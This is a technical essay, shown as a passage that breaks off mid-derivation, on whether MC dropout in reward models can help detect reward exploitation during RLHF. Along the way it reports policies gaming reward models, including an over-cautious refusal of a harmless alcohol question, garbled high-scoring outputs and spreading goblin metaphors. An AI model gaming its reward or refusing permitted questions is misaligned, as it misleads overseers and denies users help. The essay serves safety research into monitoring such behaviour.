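# Dropout in reward models: what switching it off costs in detecting reward exploitation

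## Reward models, dropout and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as summarising a post or giving advice. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weakness is that the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

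Dropout is an older and more general technique. During training, it sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero on each pass, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data. Developers usually switch it off once a reward model starts scoring, so that the same response always gets the same score. If they leave it on, the score varies from pass to pass, and some researchers use the size of that variation to judge how much to trust the score.

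### From pairs of responses to a score

The training data are comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then added one linear layer, the scoring head, to a language model that could already write summaries. The scoring head turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response.

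The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

p(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

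The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, points out that reward models with different offsets can therefore appear to disagree widely about a response even when their preferences match.

The policy is the language model that developers then optimise against the scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which grows as the policy π moves away from its starting point π₀. They did this to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained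 on.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. This is also a form of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures its strength by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the distance between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, this is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 when choosing among 1,000 responses and only about 10 when choosing among 60,000.

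### How optimisation finds the errors

Reward exploitation occurs when a policy raises its score through the reward model's errors rather than through better responses. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a long PPO run against an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. When asked how much alcohol a person can drink per day, the final policy gave no amount. It replied that the question "directly violates fundamental principles of personal responsibility" and went on to discuss liver damage and criminal charges. The training data included safety comparisons, so a likely explanation is that refusals were preferred in those comparisons and the reward model also scored a refusal highly on this harmless question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes examples of the same over-caution and of answers that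 are far too long.

Optimisation leads to such places because a score is the true quality of a response plus an error, and selecting for high scores selects for both. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of score then adds Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) points of quality on average, so this kind of error slows the improvement in quality but never reverses it.

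Gao and colleagues used a large reward model's score, the gold reward, in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the large model, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing, which independent noise could not explain. They attributed most of the fall to a shift in the inputs. As the policy changes, its responses move outside the range on which the reward model was trained, and the link between score and quality weakens. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This attribution is their interpretation of the curves, as they did not measure the shift. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the decline with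 human judges, whose preferences became anti-correlated with the reward model's scores under heavy optimisation.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find such errors, and it succeeded in over 80% of attacks on three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

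Some exploited errors involve familiar kinds of text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an increase in goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward signal intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them, and the habit spread to conversations that did not use the personality. Goblin metaphors are ordinary English, so a detector of unfamiliar text might well have passed many of them.

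### Dropout in training and in use

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to do well on its training data and badly on new data. They omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 on each training example. Because particular other units might not be present to offset a unit's errors, each unit had to compute something useful on its own. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best earlier result for a plain network was 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers, together with a limit on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130.

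Dropping units shrinks the total signal that reaches the next layer, so implementations today usually correct for this by multiplying the output of every surviving unit by 1/(1 − p), where p is the dropout probability. A unit with output h then contributes 0 with probability p and h/(1 − p) otherwise, which averages to h. This scaling increases surviving outputs by about 11% when p = 0.1 and doubles them when p = 0.5. Hinton and colleagues made the equivalent correction for p = 0.5 by halving the outgoing weights after training.

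Software libraries implement this as a switch. In training mode, the network silences a new random set of units on every pass. In evaluation mode, dropout is off, so all units take part and the output is deterministic.

Hinton and colleagues also described evaluation mode as an approximate average over many networks. Each pattern of silenced units defines a slightly different network, so a layer of N units contains 2^N networks that share their weights. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the full network gives exactly the geometric mean of their predictions. The average doesn't show how much the networks differ. For example, two responses might both score 2.0 in evaluation mode, but over repeated passes with dropout on, one might range from 1.8 to 2.2 and the other from −1 to 5.

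### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Whether that spread is useful depends on what it reflects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels themselves, and it stays however much data one collects. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate them, for a label Y, an input X and model parameters θ:

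Var[Y | X] = Var over θ of E[Y | X, θ] + average over θ of Var[Y | X, θ].

The first term measures epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the predictions of plausible models differ. The second measures aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that remains in the label even when one model is taken as correct.

Suppose a rater compares two responses, and let Y be 1 if the rater prefers the left one and 0 otherwise. In one case, every plausible reward model puts the probability that Y is 1 at 50%, because the responses are equally good and raters split. In another, half of the plausible models put that probability at 100% and half put it at 0%. The overall prediction is 50% and the total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but the variance is entirely aleatoric in the first and entirely epistemic in the second, and only the second should worry an overseer.

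Disagreement among raters is therefore a poor way to detect unfamiliar outputs, because raters often disagree about familiar ones. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%, all on short summaries of Reddit posts. A detector based on that disagreement would constantly flag ordinary material. It could also miss the most important cases, since raters shown a response with random text in the middle would presumably agree that it was bad. The reward model's high score for such a response comes from a lack of knowledge, not from label noise.

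### Heads that predict their own variance

One popular design gives the reward model a second output, so that it returns a variance along with the score. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained such a model, URM, on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. The usual maximum-likelihood training fits the predicted variance to the average squared gap between the ratings and the predicted mean. The variance therefore reflects how much labels scatter around the prediction on responses like those in the training set. For a response unlike any of them, both the variance and the score are extrapolations that no label has corrected. Lou and colleagues treat the variance as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and add an ensemble of three URMs to capture epistemic uncertainty.

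Sun and colleagues' PURM learns its variance from preference pairs alone. Training lowers the variance on pairs where the model's scores agree with the label and raises it on pairs where they disagree. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the reported uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as expected of a measure of label noise.

Both teams also report higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data, which counts against the view that the uncertainty reflects only label noise. URM was tested on multiplications of random numbers. The sample answers that Lou and colleagues print are all correct, so the variance flagged an unusual type of text, not a wrongly scored response. PURM's uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. These are large changes of subject or language, much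 easier to detect than a policy's gradual drift within one kind of conversation.

PURM also measures uncertainty in a way that could hide exploitation. Sun and colleagues define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other responses. A response that suddenly scores far above the rest overlaps with few of them, so it counts as certain when catching exploitation would require it to count as uncertain. In their PPO run, uncertainty dropped sharply between steps 200 and 300 while the reward shot up. They take this to mean that the policy had found an effective strategy, but an undeserved jump in score would produce the same drop.

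Penalising uncertain responses still helped. With PURM's penalty, the score from a separate reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, began to fall at around step 3,000 instead of 1,500. Lou and colleagues also got better policies by penalising high-variance responses. Steering a policy away from responses where labels are noisy may help in itself, so neither experiment shows that the variance indicated exploitation.

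### Three ways to estimate what the model lacks

Three families of methods aim at epistemic uncertainty directly.

- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps dropout on during scoring and passes the same response through the network several times. The spread of the scores serves as the uncertainty, and a single trained network is enough.
- A deep ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately, for instance from different random seeds, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty. It multiplies the cost of training, although cheaper versions share one language model and train only separate heads or small adapters.
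- A last-layer Bayesian method leaves the language model as it is and keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the final scoring layer, usually a Gaussian centred on the trained values (the Laplace approximation). Responses whose internal representation differs from anything in the training pairs then get a wide range of plausible scores.

Some evidence suggests that such spreads carry information, at least far from ordinary text. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in random seed and measured how their disagreement correlated with a gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from their adversarial policy, where more disagreement went with lower quality. The second test was a favourable one, because they had trained the adversarial policy to find responses that one model scored high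 and the other low. Normal training does not reward such disagreement, and dropout passes through one network may differ far less than two separately trained models. It is therefore unclear whether a deterministic score leaves out information that an overseer could have had with little extra computation.

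## What training code and reports say about dropout

A developer can turn dropout on or off separately in the policy, in the reward model while it trains, and in the reward model while it scores the policy's responses. Most published RLHF recipes turn it off throughout training, and nearly all the reasons their developers give concern the policy. An overseer who wants a warning about unfamiliar outputs needs dropout only while the reward model scores responses.

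### How the practice spread

In OpenAI's early work on learning from human preferences, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They turned dropout off in the reward model and trained it for a single epoch (one pass through the data) to avoid overfitting to their few human labels. The style tasks used as few as 5,000 comparisons. A network that sees each comparison once has little chance to memorise it, which removes much of the original reason for dropout. Dropout can still help in a single epoch, though. The project's supervised baselines also trained for one epoch, and they worked best with a dropout rate of 0.1.

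Ziegler and colleagues also trained the policy without dropout and gave no reason. They expected the policy, as it changed, to produce text unlike the reward model's training data, and they addressed this with the KL penalty and fresh labels. In one version of the experiment, they kept collecting human comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. Fresh labels can correct reward model errors, whereas variance in the model's predictions could at best flag them, but people must keep labelling throughout training.

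Other developers then copied the setting. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, lists "Disable dropout" among the details of policy training and cites Ziegler and colleagues' sentence about the policy. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) gave a reason in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces OpenAI's later summarisation work with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They wrote that with dropout on, the log probabilities of tokens are not reproducible, which makes the KL penalty unreliable and disturbs PPO's probability ratios. They also turned dropout off in supervised fine-tuning and in the reward model, "for consistency".

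*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, also describes switching dropout off for both reward-model training and reinforcement learning, again citing Ziegler and colleagues. The stated benefit is a more accurate estimate of the KL penalty, which involves only the policy and the reference model. In the reinforcement learning stage described there, the rewards came from automatic checks of the answers. The reward model only supplied the starting weights for the value model, which predicts how much reward to expect, so that stage had no learned score for a warning to apply to.

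### What dropout does to a policy update

For each token in a response, PPO divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the policy that generated the response. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first weight update, because the two policies are still the same network. PPO multiplies the ratio by the token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. It also clips the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that a batch of data stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough.

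Dropout breaks the equality, because each pass silences different units. Here is an invented example with three tokens and no change in the weights:

| Token | Probability when generated | Probability on a second pass | Ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.30 | +0.26 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

If the second token has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient, as though earlier updates had already made the token much more likely. Clipping also removes the third token's gradient if its advantage is negative. In both cases, the policy learns nothing from the token solely because of which units dropout randomly dropped.

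Dropout also distorts the KL penalty. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty should be zero. But if the reference model's pass produced the first column of probabilities and the policy's pass produced the second, the log-ratios would sum to about −0.20. With β = 0.1, this would wrongly add 0.02 points to the response's reward. The error grows with response length. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token have a combined standard deviation of 1 over 100 tokens, or 0.1 points of reward at the same β.

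Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation advises users to check that the average ratio stays around 1.0, but the average can stay there despite dropout noise. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities on the two passes, and the policy samples tokens from p₁, the expected ratio is Σ p₁ × (p₂/p₁) = Σ p₂ = 1, however much the individual ratios vary. The library also logs the variance of the ratio, which would reveal the noise.

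### Consistent Dropout

Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage from dropout on simulated control tasks and Atari games. They first took an untrained four-layer GPT network, recorded its most likely action in a given state, and scored that action again with different units dropped. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the average log probability was −1.14, compared with −0.83 without dropout. The probability ratio is about exp(−0.31) = 0.73, already outside PPO's usual range. The average for a simpler three-layer network fell only to −0.84 at the same rate.

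They then trained GPT policies with PPO on HalfCheetah, a task where a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The policies never did better than random with ordinary dropout at any of the rates they tried. Simpler networks learned, but at a dropout rate of 0.1 they reached only 61% of the performance of networks without dropout.

The remedy was to store the mask, the record of which units dropout had silenced, and apply it again during the update. Hausknecht and Wagener justify this by treating the mask m as part of the policy's action a in state s:

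log π(a, m | s) = log p(m) + log π(a | s, m).

The probability of drawing a mask, p(m), does not depend on the network's weights, so it disappears from the gradient, leaving only the gradient for the network that chose the action. With stored masks, the GPT policies trained stably at every dropout rate. The simpler networks recovered to 95% of the no-dropout performance on HalfCheetah at a dropout rate of 0.1. Training that instead averaged over freshly drawn masks remained highly unstable, even with 100 samples.

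So dropout and policy training are compatible if the code tracks the masks. On the control tasks, however, networks without dropout did slightly better on average, and policies trained with stored masks scored higher when Hausknecht and Wagener turned dropout off for evaluation. Their GPT had only 64 units per hidden layer and controlled a simulated body, so the sizes of these effects may differ in language models, though the mismatch itself would occur in a network of any size.

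Turning off dropout also no longer guarantees a ratio of 1, because many developers now generate responses with vLLM, a fast inference engine, and update the policy in separate training software. This creates a mismatch between sampling and training that can make training unstable, according to Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* documentation. Developers usually correct for the mismatch and keep the faster engine.

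### Why this reason does not apply to the reward model

The policy's probabilities appear in both the KL penalty and PPO's ratio. The reward model contributes only the score r(x, y), which training treats as fixed for that response. Training never divides one reward-model output by another from an earlier pass, so random variation in the score cannot push a ratio away from 1.

It would make the updates noisier. Suppose dropout changes the score to r + ε, where ε averages zero for any given response. The basic policy gradient is then

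E[(r + ε) ∇log π(y|x)] = E[r ∇log π(y|x)],

because the ε term averages out. The expected direction of the update stays the same, while individual updates vary more. Two qualifications apply. The average score over many masks can differ somewhat from the score in evaluation mode, since the network is not linear. And many trainers clip or rescale rewards, after which the noise no longer cancels exactly.

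Rescaling scores can make dropout noise a serious problem. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the trainer samples several responses to one prompt and rates each against the others, typically dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group of similar responses had scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 without dropout, and dropout added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, noise would make up 0.09/(0.04 + 0.09), or 69%, of the variance in scores. The trainer would then reward some responses mostly because noise happened to raise their scores. Averaging ten passes would reduce the noise's share to 18%. A single pass in evaluation mode removes the noise and takes a tenth of the computation of averaging ten passes.

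Dropout noise affects best-of-N sampling differently, because this method selects the highest-scoring response. With the same noise and 1,000 equally good responses, the selected response's single-pass score would be about one point too high on average. If the responses differed in quality, noise would also partly determine which one was selected.

Reproducibility is the other argument for a fixed score. It lets a developer rerun an experiment, compare two reward models on the same benchmark, or trace a strange training run back to the response that caused it. EasyDeL, a training library, turns dropout off by default during reward model training, for "more deterministic behavior", and recommends this setting. But a developer could keep dropout on during scoring and still get repeatable results, including the spread over several passes, by fixing the random seed for each response.

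### Keeping the fixed score and adding random passes

These reasons support using a deterministic score as the reward. They do not prevent a developer from running extra passes for another purpose. The three settings have different consequences:

| Where dropout is off | Main reason | Effect on a later uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Reproducible log probabilities | None |
| Reward model, during training | Little overfitting in one epoch; consistency with the policy | The network never learns to work with units missing, so the spread is harder to interpret |
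| Reward model, during scoring | Repeatable scores and less noisy advantages | No spread unless extra passes turn dropout back on |

One arrangement is consistent with all the reasons above. The reward model scores each response once in evaluation mode to produce the reward. The same model then scores the response several more times with dropout on (MC dropout), and the trainer records the standard deviation of those scores. If the developer uses the standard deviation only for monitoring, the extra passes don't change the policy's training. The developer could set an alarm for when the average standard deviation starts to rise, or use it to select responses for a person to read.

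If the developer instead subtracts the spread from the reward, the reward becomes somewhat noisy again. For roughly normal scores, a standard deviation estimated from K passes has a relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)). With ten passes this is 24%, so a penalty of 0.5 points would typically be off by about 0.12. The developer can reduce this error with more passes or a smaller penalty. The extra passes also take computing time, though they need no gradients and can run in parallel.

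### What the libraries do by default

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models with preferences and rewards, has a `disable_dropout` setting. The *Reward Modeling* documentation from April 2025 lists it as on by default for reward-model training and gives no reason. The default was the same in a copy of the *TRL documentation* from August 2026.

For GRPO, TRL does the opposite and leaves any dropout in the policy active by default, although here Hugging Face does give a reason for disabling it. With dropout on, the policy could produce different log probabilities for the same input, which matters when training uses a reference model. TRL's defaults therefore disable dropout where this reason does not apply, but not in GRPO, where it can. The GRPO default has some justification, because TRL also sets the KL coefficient to zero by default and so uses no reference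 model. By default it also goes through each batch only once, and a trainer that makes a single update per batch can use the same forward pass for both probabilities in the ratio between the new and old policies.

Ziegler and colleagues relied on a single epoch to prevent overfitting, whereas TRL's reward trainer runs for three by default. An appendix to *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggests that, when training data is limited, dropout should be off in the first epoch and its rate should rise in later ones. By that reasoning, dropout would have some use in the second and third epochs of reward-model training, apart from any role in estimating uncertainty.

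The documentation for verl, a reinforcement learning library, describes an option for overriding a model's original configuration, "mainly dropout". PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.training._model_util* contains a function that finds every dropout layer with a non-zero rate, prints a warning for each and sets the rate to zero. Evaluation mode leaves the rates in place, but after this function has run, a developer who wants random passes must restore the rates as well as put the network back in training mode.

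### Whether there is any dropout left to turn off

GPT-2 (2019), the basis of Ziegler and colleagues' reward model, used a dropout rate of 0.1, as did BERT and T5, two other widely used language models of the period. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes a steady decline since then. Meta's LLaMA report does not mention dropout, and Liu, Bauer and Manning write that developers generally do not use it in pretraining large language models. The explanation is that a model trained for a single epoch sees most of its text only once, so it overfits very little.

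Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout helps anyway. They pretrained BERT-base, which learns to fill in missing words, and two Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They compared training without dropout to training with it at rates of 0.1 or 0.3, and tried "early dropout", which stops after the first 35% of training. Without dropout, the models predicted text better, the Pythia models did better on a grammar test, and BERT did better on question answering and marginally better on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than no dropout.

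These models are small by current standards, and the study is better evidence of a trend than of what any particular developer does in 2026. But it gives developers no apparent reason to bring dropout back into pretraining. Liu and colleagues also found that one method of editing facts worked better in BERT trained without dropout. They hypothesize that dropout encourages a network to store several independent copies of a fact. If so, a network pretrained without dropout has fewer copies, and silencing units at scoring time could disrupt it in ways that have little to do with whether a response is unfamiliar.

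`disable_dropout` may change nothing in a reward model whose base model has no dropout layers or already sets their rates to zero. A developer who wants MC dropout in such a model has to add it and choose where to put it, what rate to use, and whether to train the reward model with it.

The most common remaining source of dropout is probably low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains small added matrices, called adapters, that can have their own dropout. Hugging Face's example of training a reward model with LoRA sets the adapters' dropout rate to 0.1, but the reward trainer disables dropout by default, and the documentation doesn't make clear which setting takes effect. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* documentation also lists a LoRA dropout setting for reward-model training. If the rate stays above zero, the trained network has learned to work with dropout. Repeated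 passes with dropout on then vary only the adapters' contribution, while the frozen base model computes the same function each time. Any error from the base model's own representation of the text would therefore appear in every pass.

Serving the reward model adds a practical obstacle to using dropout. OpenRLHF lets a developer host a large reward model on a separate server, which the trainer contacts over HTTP for scores. The example command sets options such as numerical precision, maximum length and batch size, but not dropout. OpenRLHF also accepts a reward function written in Python, so a team could write one that returns the evaluation-mode score and logs the spread of scores over several passes with dropout on. That would take some engineering and require a reward model with dropout layers.

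## What each method's variance measures

The spread of a reward model's scores for a response can warn that the response is unfamiliar only if the spread is larger for responses unlike the training data. Dropout's spread depends on the trained weights, the response's features and a dropout rate that the developer chooses. The spread from a last-layer Laplace approximation depends on which features differed between the responses that raters compared. An ensemble's spread depends on its members' initial weights and how far training moved them. None of the three methods can detect an error that is the same in all the scores for a response.

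### MC dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the main argument for treating the spread of predictions under dropout as a measure of uncertainty. It presents the method as a way to recover "information from existing models that has been thrown away so far".

The argument starts from Bayesian inference. A prior distribution p(ω) describes which network weights ω are plausible before training, and conditioning on the data gives a posterior distribution p(ω | data). Networks drawn from the posterior make similar predictions where the data determine the answer and different predictions where they do not, so the variance of their predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω), fitted as closely to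 the posterior as its form allows.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that dropout already samples from:

1. Each layer has a matrix of trained weights, M. Setting a random selection of its columns to zero, one for each silenced unit, gives a random matrix. These random matrices together define q.
2. The distance between q and the posterior is the KL divergence. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising −E[log p(data | ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior), where the expectation is over weights drawn from q.
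3. Drawing one mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. This estimate is the ordinary training loss with dropout on.
4. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay.

Training with dropout and weight decay therefore fits q without changing the code. After training, each pass with a new mask scores the response with one network drawn from q, and the variance of the scores over many passes estimates epistemic uncertainty.

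The derivation holds for networks of any depth, as long as dropout comes before every layer of weights. A reward model with dropout only before its scoring head treats all its other weights as known exactly. With preference data, both responses in a pair also need the same dropout mask, because the pair is one training example and each draw from q is a single network that scores both. Standard dropout layers instead sample a mask independently for each response in a batch.

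In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values well beyond the end of the record. In evaluation mode, the network returned an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, its prediction was still implausible, but the output varied widely between passes.

### Why more data need not narrow the spread

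A posterior narrows as data accumulate. In a 2016 workshop paper, Ian Osband objected that dropout's spread need not narrow. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) corrected the derivation and proved a general version. Dropout training minimises the average loss over examples and masks. If a developer copies every example a thousand times, that average stays the same, so training arrives at the same weights and, with the same dropout rate, the same spread. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would have become far more certain.

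The proof assumes a fixed weight penalty, but in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty per example shrinks as the dataset grows. A weaker penalty allows larger weights, which generally increase the spread, so shrinking the penalty does not fix the method.

Osband and colleagues also showed that an agent relying on the spread can keep choosing the worse of two options at a rate that never falls to zero, however many outcomes it has seen. This happens when the agent makes each choice by running one dropout pass per option and taking the higher estimate. On any pass, there is some chance that the mask drops every unit estimating the better option.

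Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for the simplest possible network, K units that together estimate the mean ȳ of some data. At dropout rate p, the variance after training is

Var = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)².

The formula includes neither the number of data points nor their scatter. For 500 units and a mean of 10, it gives a variance of 0.050 at p = 0.2 and 0.199 at p = 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on data with standard deviations of 1 and then 10. They measured variances of 0.058 and 0.076 at p = 0.2, and 0.214 and 0.249 at p = 0.5.

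The factor ȳ² makes the standard deviation proportional to the size of the output. Training raises a policy's scores, which could by itself set off an alarm based on rising dropout spread.

Supporters of MC dropout accept the point about fixed rates. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) call a fixed rate a degeneracy because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They say the rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate, and they learn it by gradient descent along with the weights. On noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell. The rates fell slowly, given that 10,000 points leave almost no doubt about a straight line.

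A poorly chosen dropout rate can also harm the predictions themselves. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that, for image classifiers, a rate of 0.1 worked best on the small CIFAR-10 images but did badly with a larger network on ImageNet, where the experiments used 0.05.

### The dispute over whether MC dropout is Bayesian

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues objected to the form of q, dropout's approximation to the posterior. If dropout can set P weights to zero, the network has only 2^P possible versions, and q gives zero probability to every other setting of the weights. They demonstrated this with a ten-weight model whose true weights they knew. None of its 1,024 versions matched the true weights, so the KL divergence from the exact posterior to q was infinite. For several Gaussian approximations, it was between 0.8 and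 4.2.

This test is too strict for detecting unfamiliar outputs. An ensemble of five networks also gives zero probability to every other network, but its disagreement may still be informative. A detector needs a spread that is larger on unfamiliar outputs, which does not require q to contain the true network.

Le Folgoc and colleagues' second objection bears more directly on detection. They noted that training fits the weights but never updates the distribution of the masks, which stays at its prior. The possible networks are the trained network and copies of it with some weights set to zero. The trained weights and the dropout rate determine what those copies are and how probable each is, so the data influence the spread only through the weights.

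Learning the dropout rate only partly answers this objection. A layer uses the same rate for every response, so lowering it shrinks all the spreads, but detecting exploitation requires identifying which of two responses should have the larger spread.

### What survives without dropout in training

The variational argument requires dropout during training, because training fits q. Most published recipes turn dropout off and many base models have none, so the argument does not cover a typical reward model. If a developer adds dropout only for scoring, the spread measures how much the score changes when some units are missing.

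Adding dropout afterwards takes little code. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026), a study of training language models for reasoning, did this for Qwen and Llama models, whose standard blocks expose no dropout layer to switch on. The code attached dropout at a rate of 0.1 to the outputs of the last four layers, ran five passes and then removed the dropout. The study used the spread across passes only as a diagnostic and trained on the ordinary single-pass output.

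Some evidence suggests that sensitivity to dropout can serve as a measure of uncertainty. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) compared dropout added after training with dropout used throughout, on standard regression datasets and on counting people in crowd photographs. The added dropout was competitive only when the spread of its predictions was suitably rescaled. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) instead adjusts the dropout rate, choosing after training the rate that makes the known labels most probable.

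Both corrections need labelled examples, and a developer's labels come mostly from familiar responses. The corrections can make the spread the right size on average for those responses, but a single multiplier cannot change which of two responses has the larger spread.

### A linear head with two features

The formulas are easiest to compare if we consider only the scoring head. The head takes a vector of features z from the language model and returns r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where w is the vector of trained weights.

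A constructed example has two features, quality and length. In every training comparison, one response is one unit better and one unit longer than the other, so their feature difference is always (1, 1). Raters choose the better, longer response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons therefore determine only that the two weights sum to about 1. The weights (1, 0), which reward only quality, fit the data exactly as well as (0, 1), which reward only length. A mild penalty on squared weights breaks the tie in favor of w = (0.5, 0.5).

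The policy now produces two responses. The ordinary one has features (4.24, 4.24) and scores 4.24. The padded one has features (0, 6), meaning it is very long but has no quality, and scores 3.0. If people care only about quality, the padded response should score 0, and no training comparison could have revealed this error.

### Dropout on the head's inputs

With dropout on the features, one pass returns

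r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ dᵢ / (1 − p),

where dᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The variance of dᵢ is p(1 − p), so the variance of dᵢ/(1 − p) is p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the variances add:

Var = p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ² zᵢ².

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) derives the same result for a general linear layer.

At p = 0.1 the first factor is 1/9. The ordinary response has a variance of (0.25 × 18 + 0.25 × 18)/9 = 1.0, and the padded response has (0.25 × 36)/9 = 1.0, so dropout gives no reason to trust one less than the other. At p = 0.2 both variances are 2.25. Doubling the number of comparisons would leave both almost unchanged, because the weights would hardly move.

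The formula uses the size of each feature's contribution to the score, but not whether the training data made it possible to estimate that contribution separately. If a feature never varied in training and weight decay has reduced its weight to zero, then wᵢ²zᵢ² is zero however large the feature becomes. The feature then adds nothing to the dropout variance, even though the developer has no evidence that zero is the right weight.

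The two responses in this example have the same dropout variance because the weights are equal and both feature vectors have length 6. Real heads have thousands of unequal weights, so their dropout variance differs between responses. But many current language models normalise the feature vector just before the head, which keeps its size similar across responses. The remaining differences then depend on whether a response's large features are multiplied by large weights.

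One method in the *RewardUQ* comparison places dropout in almost this position, directly before a language model's output layer. The method derives the reward from the probabilities that the model assigns to the response's tokens, so the variance formula applies to the raw outputs for each token and only indirectly to the reward.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace method estimates how far the head's weights could move before they fit the training data noticeably worse. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply it to a reward model after ordinary training.

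Let L(w) be the total loss over all comparisons plus the weight penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², and let w* be the trained weights, which minimise it. The slope of L is zero at w*, so nearby

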